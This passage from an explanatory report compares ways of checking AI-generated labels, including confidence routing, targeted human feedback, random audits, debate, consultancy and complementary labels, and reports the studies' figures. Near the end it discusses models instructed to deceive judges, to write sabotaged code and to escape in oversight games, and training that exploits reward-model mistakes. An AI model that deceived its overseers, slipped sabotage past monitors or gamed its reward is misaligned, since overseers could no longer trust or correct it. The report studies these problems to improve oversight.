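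Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw only the search results and evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and using their votes for those sentences raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. These raters completed 14.8 ratings an hour, so 1,540 ratings would take about 104 hours and cost about $1,250 at $12 an hour. That buys about 67 more correct labels than the AI alone, at roughly $19 each, which is worthwhile if a wrong label would cost the buyer more than that.

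The evidence accounts for only part of the improvement from 71.3% to 84.5%. Workers from earlier rounds could take part again and may have improved with practice. In the comparison between separate groups, which is a fairer test, the evidence raised single-rater accuracy by 6 points.

### When raters get better

By a later wave, the same pool of crowd workers had more practice at fact-checking, and single unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing the 280 sentences to a majority vote of unassisted raters gave 90.3% accuracy overall. Adding the evidence gave 90.5%, which was not a significant improvement.

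The full display of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence now reduced single-rater accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practised raters were right more often on their own, so following the AI could replace more of their correct judgements with wrong ones.

A buyer who tests an assistant once, with new raters, could therefore keep paying for it after it has stopped helping. To guard against this, the buyer can have some raters work without the assistant throughout the project, on a random share of the same outputs, and compare the two groups' accuracy every few weeks. The judge's accuracy also changes when the buyer switches to a newer model. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and a stronger judge might be more accurate than crowd workers even where its confidence is low. The buyer would then have to lower the confidence threshold or send the low-confidence outputs to experts.

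### Using a reward model to find doubtful labels

The DeepMind method corrects only the sentences that people check. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to make each human label correct other labels too. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback, is for preference pairs and works in rounds:

1. A general-purpose language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair.
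2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, the developer subtracts the reward of the labelled loser from the reward of the labelled winner and ranks the pairs by the result.
4. Where the result is strongly negative, the label contradicts the pattern in the other labels, and the developer reverses it without asking anyone. People label the next pairs up the ranking, where the reward model's disagreement is weaker.
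5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the AI labels with clearly positive results, then returns to step 3.

Suppose GPT-4o labels answer A as better than answer B, but the reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.0. A's score minus B's is −0.5, so the label looks doubtful. The label may be wrong, or the right choice may depend on something the reward model hasn't learned. A person's choice decides the label for that pair and helps train the next reward model to score similar pairs.

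Xu and colleagues ran the loop on a random quarter of each dataset, with people labelling 4% of that quarter per round. The final reward model then labelled the whole dataset. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of 161,000 pairs, the reward model reached 89.6% accuracy on test pairs after people had labelled 6% of the full dataset. GPT-4o's own labels were right 74.7% of the time. At 40 cents each, the roughly 9,700 human labels would cost $3,900, compared with $64,400 for labelling the full dataset. On TL;DR, which has 93,000 pairs of summaries, human labels on 7% raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%.

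Besides choosing the right pairs, the developer has to repeat each human label, four times in most of the experiments, and leave out AI labels close to the doubtful region. Otherwise, a few thousand corrections have little effect, because a much larger number of uncorrected labels contradict them. In a test on HH-RLHF that began with labels from the smaller GPT-4o mini, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% over five rounds. Without the repetition and filtering, it reached only 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels.

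A language model trained on the resulting labels with DPO on HH-RLHF beat its starting version 58.1% of the time, according to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The win rate was 55.7% with human labels on every pair, 52.5% when people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs, and 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels alone.

The 6% to 7% is probably too optimistic for a buyer with real raters, because Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels. They trained a reward model on all the choices already in the datasets and reversed the ones it disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then treated the result as the human labels. They argued that the original choices contained many mistakes, and a model trained on the reversed labels did achieve a higher win rate. But the reversals also meant that the simulated raters gave answers that are easy for a reward model to learn.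 Real raters would make more mistakes, especially on the hard pairs that the method sends them, and the method would repeat each mistake four times in the training data.

### How large should the review budget be?

If the AI mislabels 12% of the outputs, people have to review at least 12% of them to fix every error. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this minimum as a starting budget for human review. One AI model labels every item, and then the same model or another one estimates the probability that each label is wrong. People review the labels most likely to be wrong by that estimate until the budget runs out.

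Lin and colleagues tried this on six classification datasets of images, tweets and questions about medical scans. GPT-4o's error rates, and therefore the review budgets, ranged from about 10% to 34%. The researchers then trained small models on the partly corrected labels. On five datasets, the models' accuracy was within 2 percentage points of that of a model trained entirely on human labels, and on the sixth the gap was 3.3 points.

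The minimum budget leaves some errors unreviewed because every critic also flags some correct labels. On the questions about medical scans, GPT-4o gave 283 wrong labels out of about 940. When it checked its own work, the 283 labels it rated most suspicious included 160 errors and 123 correct labels, so 123 errors went unreviewed. Accuracy still rose from 70% to 87%, while reviewing 283 random labels would have raised it only to 79%. The best critic among the other models found 170 errors, slightly more than GPT-4o.

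Lin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the AI's error rate and adding a buffer. A 10% buffer nearly closed the remaining accuracy gap on four of the six datasets and greatly reduced it on the other two. The buffer also protects a buyer who measured the error rate on a small sample. If an expert finds 12 errors in 100 random labels, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 20%.

These experiments assumed that the reviewers were always right. If reviewers are right only 71% of the time, as the crowd was on DeepMind's doubtful sentences, having them check more labels replaces some of the AI's errors with human ones. It can also lower accuracy once they start checking labels that the AI gets right more often than they do.

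Selecting labels for training also differs from selecting them to estimate an average. Lin and colleagues chose labels at random, favouring suspicious ones, and applied the weights that keep a pass rate unbiased. On a dataset of car photographs, the resulting model was 12% accurate, compared with 86% when they reviewed the most suspicious labels and weighted every correction equally. Some of the probabilities in the first method were so small that a few corrections had enormous weights.

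### Errors that never reach a person

Routing by confidence can't fix errors the AI makes confidently. In the DeepMind study, the AI judge was wrong on about 236 sentences. About 111 of these were among the 280 sentences that went to people, but the other 125, more than half, were among the 1,638 verdicts accepted without a check. Even if people had labelled all 280 sentences correctly, overall accuracy would have reached only 93.5%.

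That judge was fairly well calibrated, so its more confident verdicts were right more often. A buyer can't assume that every model is well calibrated, because the TikTok classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels sometimes assigned very high confidence to wrong labels. Running a judge many times also doesn't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. A judge with outdated training data and no web access could pass the "Zuma" answer in all 50 runs, which would give it a confidence of 1.

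RLTHF can miss errors in a similar way. If GPT-4o consistently rates longer answers higher, the reward model learns to do the same, and the mistaken labels end up at the top of the ranking, among the most trusted. Xu and colleagues have people check a few of the top labels before the first round, but these make up less than 0.1% of the data.

Another option is to accept a label only when two different models agree. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) did this to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, pairing models from different companies and having people settle disagreements. If one model is wrong on 8.7% of entries and the other on 4.4%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on at most 0.4%. But in practice the errors were not fully independent. A hyphen at a line break led three of the four models to read the name "Taibout" as "Taitbout", and the mistake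 remained after both rounds of checking.

### Auditing the labels that nobody checked

The remedy is to send people a random sample of the accepted labels as well. Yi did so with 60 accepted entries and found no errors. If a share e of the accepted labels is wrong, the probability that n random checks find nothing is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If the true error rate is 4.9%, 60 checks have a 5% chance of finding no errors. A clean audit of 60 therefore rules out error rates above about 4.9%, at 95% confidence, but it can't confirm the 0.4% that Yi's calculation predicts. After a clean audit of n checks, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. The table uses the exact formula and assumes that an expert check costs $9, or six minutes at $90 an hour.

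| Random checks | Cost | Highest plausible error rate if none is wrong | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong | Chance if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $180 | 13.9% | 18% | 64% |
| 60 | $540 | 4.9% | 45% | 95% |
| 100 | $900 | 3.0% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | $2,700 | 1.0% | 95% | over 99% |
| 750 | $6,750 | 0.4% | over 99% | over 99% |

In the DeepMind study, 7.6% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, so an audit of 60 would have had more than a 99% chance of finding at least one error. Rarer errors take many more checks to rule out. A buyer who can tolerate only one wrong label in a thousand would need about 3,000 checks without finding an error, or $27,000 of expert time, so a small budget can't establish that level of accuracy by random audit alone.

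The people who audit accepted labels must be more accurate than the AI on those labels, and ordinary raters may not be. On the 1,638 accepted sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the crowd's majority vote about 82%. If their errors were independent, about three in four disagreements would be the crowd's mistake. An audit by the same crowd would therefore make the AI look much worse than it was. Experts can do the audit instead, or examine only the disagreements, although the second option misses errors the crowd and the AI share.

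Auditors should also give their own label before they see the AI's. Yi cites a 2025 study by Hope Schroeder and colleagues in which people who were shown a language model's labels were more confident but no faster, and gave answers closer to the model's. An audit with that bias would miss some of the AI's errors.

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on one topic. If medical answers make up 5% of the accepted outputs, 60 random checks will include about three of them. A buyer worried about medical answers can check 60 of them separately for another $540. If several are wrong, the safest response is to send every medical question to people, whatever the judge's confidence, until a new audit shows the judge has improved.

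## What can raters contribute when they cannot judge an answer unaided?

An audit works only if the auditor can recognise a wrong label. Most crowd workers can't tell whether an answer about surgery is right, and some outputs draw on so many fields that no single expert can judge them. These raters may still help by questioning the model, ruling out wrong answers or judging an argument between two models.

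### Supervision by non-experts

To test these methods, researchers need questions that the raters can't answer but someone else can. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then check how well they did. If the non-experts come close to expert accuracy, the same method might work on questions that no expert can check.

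Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, with published answer keys in place of the experts. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model while answering 100 four-option questions. One group answered MMLU exam questions, and the other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

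| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model were about 10 points more accurate than the model at its best. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation in between to spot contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation and looked for it in the story.

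Each dataset had only four participants, after Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for doing better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which helped them learn which tactics worked. A rater supervising a model on unsolved problems would not have that feedback. The participants were also overconfident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

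### What the raters already knew

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed these conversations. On MMLU, participants sent fewer messages on questions they got right (4.5 on average) than on questions they got wrong (5.6), and they were most accurate when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. But the pattern also fits a simpler strategy of answering when you know the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

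A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose participants knew the answers to a share k of the MMLU questions and guessed among the four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy of 57.2% then gives

k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.572, so k = 0.43.

If they accepted the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, and it was right on 57.2% of those, their accuracy would be 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, close to the 75.4% they actually scored. This strategy could therefore explain the whole gain on MMLU without anyone catching a mistake in the model's reasoning. But the model was probably less accurate on the questions that people found hard, which would leave some of the gain unexplained.

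For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, about 5 points below the participants' actual score. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and success on this task. Looking up quotations may have helped these participants, since they could use the text to catch the model's errors.

Raters who follow the simple strategy improve on the model only where they know the answer and the model gets it wrong. As models learn more of what raters know, these raters contribute less and eventually nothing.

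### Twenty minutes of research per question

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on difficult two-option questions. In the first, 192 people recruited through Prolific discussed questions with GPT-3.5. They were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, which was right 75% of the time. A second group also read the model's arguments for both options and reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

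The second experiment gave raters much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

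GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The freelancers were right 74% of the time without the research questions and 73% with them. Each freelancer spent about 16 hours on research, but on average they did no better than someone who accepted GPT-4's answers. Experts reviewed the research questions for the answers GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

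Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. When some found no contrary evidence, they took that as proof that the answer was right. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Raters who search for errors and find none can justifiably become a little more confident in an answer. If GPT-4 is right 75% of the time and a search would expose 30% of its errors, finding nothing should raise a rater's confidence to 81%. But the rater should also lose a lot of confidence whenever a search exposes an error, so the rater's log odds that GPT-4 is right should fall on average across many wrong answers. In the experiment they rose, which is why Recchia and colleagues describe the result as confirmation bias.

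DeepMind's crowd workers benefited from seeing evidence, but they were checking claims that a short quotation could often settle. A non-expert who finds the right page on evidence law may still not know how to apply it. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested, and both models date from 2023. The team recommends comparing any new method with accepting the model's answer, which is a harder test than comparing it with people working alone.

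### Ruling out one option

A specialist who can't give the right answer may still know that one option is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't cardiovascular without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such judgements to estimate a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The method assumes that each option belongs to one specialist's field:

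1. For each question, pick one of the K options at random.
2. Ask the specialist in that field whether the option is correct.
3. If the specialist says yes, record an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, record a complementary label, which rules out that option.

Let A be the model's accuracy, and consider the questions with complementary labels. When the model is right, the specialist can't have ruled out its answer. When it is wrong, its answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of them. The share R of the model's answers that specialists ruled out is therefore, on average,

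R = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which rearranges to A = 1 − (K − 1) × R.

With four options and 10% of the model's answers ruled out, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%.

Multiplying R by 3 also triples its sampling error. With n complementary labels, the variance of the estimate is 3² × 0.10 × 0.90 / n, or 0.81/n. With n ordinary labels, it is 0.70 × 0.30 / n, or 0.21/n. It therefore takes about 3.9 times as many complementary labels to match the precision of ordinary ones. In general, this ratio is 1 + (K − 2) / A.

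Because some specialists say yes, the method needs fewer than 3.9 questions to get as much information as one ordinary label provides. With four options, 400 questions to specialists produce about 100 ordinary labels and 300 complementary ones. Together these are as informative as 178 ordinary labels, which works out to about 2.25 questions for each.

A buyer who is testing only one model can simply ask the specialist in the field that the model chose. If the model answers "cardiovascular", the cardiologist's yes or no shows whether it is right, so one question gives one ordinary label. Picking options at random makes more sense when the buyer wants to reuse the labels, because randomly chosen questions produce labels that don't depend on any particular model's answers.

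### When ruling out fails

The formula requires the option to be chosen at random. If specialists instead ruled out the most obviously wrong option, which the model would seldom choose, they might rule out only 2% of the model's answers. The formula would then give an accuracy of 94% for a model that is right 70% of the time.

Specialists also have to judge correctly. If they wrongly reject 5% of the correct options put to them, the estimate in the example falls from 70% to 67%. Overlapping fields and open-ended questions cause further problems, although Yin and colleagues suggest that people could recast some open-ended tasks. For instance, when a large software system fails, each engineer can say whether the fault lies in their own component.

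Yin and colleagues generated the complementary labels from the known answers to existing benchmarks instead of collecting them from specialists, so their experiments test the statistical method but not how well specialists can provide such labels. On medical exam questions, the estimate of GPT-5 nano's accuracy from 300 complementary labels averaged 92.7% over three runs, the same as its score on the full benchmark. The standard error within a run was 2.7 points, compared with 1.5 for 300 ordinary labels.

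The method did much worse on Japanese financial reports, where the model had to choose among 16 industries and was right only about 20% of the time. By the formula, matching the precision of ordinary labels would take 1 + 14 / 0.2 = 71 times as many complementary ones. Even with 15 times as many, the standard error on the smaller version of this dataset was 16 points.

Complementary labels were also useful for choosing between AI systems. Yin and colleagues used two automated programs to search for better ways to combine calls to a language model, and scored the candidates with complementary labels. The resulting systems did better than hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. Reusable labels suit this task because one set can score every candidate. The gains may be slightly overstated, since Yin and colleagues tried two scoring methods and reported the better one.

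### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. If they are, a model trained to win would learn to tell the truth.

Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues alone. In the usual version, the experimenter has the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it selects as correct, which is closer to how people normally use a chatbot.

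*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) first tested the idea with people in every role. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had read a story that the judge couldn't see, and could reveal short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In half of the mistakes after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out.

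Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. They suggest GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for an opponent to matter. Their judges also did not have the story, so debate between humans may have helped mainly by bringing out evidence. A rater who can already see a whole computer program must instead work out whether it is correct.

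### One critique from a better-informed model

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate with a weaker model, rather than a person, as the judge. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its answer. The same stronger model also played a critic, which said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The judge, which could see the answer in full, then decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the judge heard the defence but not the critic.

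The table shows the gain in macro-F1 from debate, which here weights correct and incorrect answers equally. It also shows the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Stronger model → judge | Task | Gain in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
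| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairings and made no significant difference to the last two. The first gain fell to 7.3 when the judge had a simpler prompt, so the gains ranged from about 7 to 16 points. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers, which matters in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

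Elasky and colleagues trace the difference between the pairings to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. But there were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether either is enough by itself.

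A single critique gave almost all of the benefit of debate. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases in the pairings where debate helped. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant could not replace the critic. A buyer could therefore add one critique to each answer before an AI judge labels it, after using a small gold-labelled sample to check whether the critic is more accurate than the judge.

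It isn't clear that one critique would be enough for people. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading one argument for each side didn't make people more accurate than the model. In two 2022 experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, one or two turns of debate didn't help people answer hard questions about stories either.

### Debates with human judges

Longer debates with human judges have given better results. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people through Prolific, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued about factual claims, citing sources, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds.

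Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. When consultants argued against judges who were right, only 49% of those judges kept the correct answer. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, 9% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 23% of consultancies. Sceptical judges also did better after debates than after consultancies, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

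Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. About half of the judges began with a false belief, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Each read one debate, with three speeches of up to 100 words from each side. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group that was given consultancy, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

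The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit of debate. The debate judges started below 50%, so tossing a coin would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points. The consultancy judges started at about 50%, so guessing would not have helped them. Final accuracy was still higher with debate (57.6%) than with consultancy (48.8%), but judges with that accuracy are a weak source of labels.

Combining the judges' votes worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, small groups were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Confidence was also informative on its own, as the 28% of judgements with the highest confidence were right 75% of the time.

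Models were less dependable judges of similar debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance. After the debate, two of the three models were still far more accurate than the people. The case for human judges therefore depends on people making different mistakes from the models rather than on higher accuracy.

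### What the methods cost in rater time

The table compares the methods at $12 an hour for crowd workers and $180 for a physician. The times for short debates and for ruling out an option are assumptions.

| Method | Time per answer | Cost per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model about a story | Up to 5 minutes | Up to $1.00 | 77%, against 67% for the model at its best |
| Online research | 20 minutes | $4.00 | 74%, against 75% for the model |
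| Three-round debate | 11 minutes | $2.20 | 70%, up from 63% |
| Short written debate | 2.5 minutes | $0.50 | 58%, up from 41% |
| Ruling out one option | 2 minutes of a physician's time | $6.00 | Not tested with specialists |

The accuracies come from different questions, so we can't use them to rank the methods. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other methods. They propose testing every method by measuring how much better a model scores when it tells the truth than when it deceives the judge.

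Cost per answer also doesn't account for the accuracy of each label. By the earlier formula for noisy labels, it takes about six labels from three-round debates, at 70.1% accuracy, to match one error-free label, and these cost nearly $14 in total. With short debates, at 57.6% accuracy, it takes about 43 labels, which cost more than $21. Six minutes of an expert's time costs $9 at $90 an hour, or $18 for a physician at $180 an hour. If a suitable expert can judge the answer that quickly, paying the expert may be cheaper than helping non-experts follow a debate.

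Theoretical work suggests that debate could eventually need much less human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem an efficient debate can settle, the amount of the debate a judge must inspect to decide correctly grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Ignoring constants, a problem a million times larger would add about 20 checks. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a debate procedure for problems with stable decompositions into simpler parts. No other procedure can beat it when the only way to learn about human judgement is to ask for verdicts.

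But people make mistakes even on simple checks. If a decision needs 20 checks and a rater gets each one right 95% of the time, all 20 will be right only 36% of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees that depend on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often a person carries out the check wrongly. A buyer can estimate both rates by mixing claims with known answers into the raters' work.

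### When the model pulls further ahead

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between an overseer and its opponent widens. The paper measured the gap with Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a player with a 400-point lead should win about 91% of games. Models played four games in which an overseer tried to catch or resist a deceptive opponent. The paper then estimated how often the overseer would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher in general ability.

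| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guesses at random would be right 50% of the time. If human judges did no better than 51.7%, it would take about 870 of their verdicts to match one error-free label. The success rates fall further as the gap grows, and debate's levels off at about 50%.

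These estimates already account for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every step has to succeed. Two steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 64% of the time.

One advantage of debate in these results is that, on three of the four question sets Engels and colleagues used, more capable models were better judges but had little or no more success at misleading judges. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, general ability improved attackers more than overseers, mainly because stronger models more often wrote sabotage that worked. Human raters don't improve with each new model release, so they get debate's advantage only if AI assistance improves their judgement too.

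No people took part in these games, and the models deceived only because they were instructed to. A buyer therefore can't use the results to predict how a particular group of raters will do against a particular model, but can measure this directly by repeating a small sandwiching test whenever the model changes. If assisted raters are no more accurate than the model on questions with expert answers, the buyer has little reason to trust them to correct it on questions without expert answers.

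## When does the oversight signal saturate?

An oversight signal saturates when further labels, raters or optimisation against the labels no longer improve what the labels were meant to measure. In debate, for example, the judge's accuracy levels off near chance as the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge grows. A buyer usually sees a flat curve, which doesn't show the cause. Nearly every output may be getting the same label. Training may have started to exploit the reward model's mistakes or to fool the raters. Additional judges may be repeating one another's errors, or the gold labels may be wrong about as often as the model is. In most of these cases, more labels of the same kind won't help.

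### When nearly every output passes

A label tells the buyer most when nobody could have predicted it. If outputs pass with probability p, an error-free pass/fail label carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. At a pass rate of 50%, each label carries 1 bit. At 95% it carries 0.29 bits, so it takes about 3.5 labels to learn as much, and at 99% it takes about 12.

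Rater mistakes remove a larger share of a label's information when most outputs pass. If raters mislabel 5% of outputs, a label loses 29% of its information at a 50% pass rate and 42% at a 95% pass rate.

Harder questions can restore the signal. Suppose model A passes on 95% of questions and model B on 97%. B makes 40% fewer mistakes, but it takes about 770 labels per model for the 2-point gap to reach two standard errors. Now suppose harder questions lower both models' log odds of passing by the same amount, so that A passes on 50%. B would then pass on 63%, and about 115 labels per model would be enough. The harder questions save money unless each takes nearly seven times as long to judge.

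### Groups with equal scores

Identical labels cause a more complete loss in some kinds of training. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's score counts only in comparison with the others:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, six pass (score 1) and two fail (score 0). The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 0.58 and each failure has an advantage of −1.73. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

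If each answer passes independently with probability p, the share of eight-answer groups with equal scores is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. The table also gives the cost of one useful group when people label all eight answers at 40 cents each.

| Pass rate | Groups with equal scores | Label cost per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | $3.23 |
| 80% | 17% | $3.85 |
| 95% | 66% | $9.51 |
| 99% | 92% | $41.42 |

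Real prompts differ in difficulty, which can waste more labels than the table suggests. If the model always passes on 90% of prompts and passes half the time on the other 10%, its overall pass rate is 95%, but about 90% of groups have equal scores.

Discarding these groups after scoring them saves computation but not labels, because the raters have already done the work. To save labels, a developer has to use earlier rounds or a cheap AI judge to predict which prompts will produce mixed results, and send raters only those. A few of the excluded prompts should still go to raters each round, since the model may get worse on questions it used to answer correctly. Prompts on which all eight answers fail need a different remedy, such as a demonstration or an easier version of the task, because dropping them would not fix the failure.

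Replacing pass/fail labels with a reward model's scores makes exact ties rare but doesn't necessarily restore the signal. If four answers score 4.00 and four score 4.01, dividing each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if four had failed and four had passed. Training then gives full weight to a difference that may be only the reward model's error.

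### Optimising past what the labels support

As a model is optimised harder against a reward model, it produces more answers that the reward model overrates. The learned reward keeps rising, but true quality levels off and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" rater. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised against those, and checked the results with the gold rater.

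They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence K from the starting model. K is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. For best-of-n sampling, in which the reward model picks the best of n answers, K = ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d = √K, the gain in gold score closely followed

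gain = d(α − βd).

α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's mistakes offset the improvement. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers per prompt (n) | K | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.80 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

In this example, choosing from eight answers achieves most of the possible gain, and choosing from 22,000 does worse than choosing from eight.

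Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the model may learn to reward length and then favour answers that are far too long. Random error can't explain the decline by itself. If a score is true quality plus normally distributed noise with the same variance as quality, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

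More labels raised the peak gold score and reduced the decline that followed. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

### How much more labels buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of label quantity. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

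√(the smaller of log M and K).

If the quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of N random answers is about σ√(2 ln N) above average. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, so even a perfect reading of the labels can't do better than picking the best of them, which limits the gain to about σ√(2 ln(2M)). Keeping the model within a divergence of K from the starting model separately limits the gain to σ√(2K). The lower of the two limits applies, and Aouad and colleagues prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of it, even with noisy labels.

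The test of the rule used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold rater and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as the reward models, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fit with log M was statistically indistinguishable, at 99.0%. The fit with √log M was significantly better than with log M only for the larger models.

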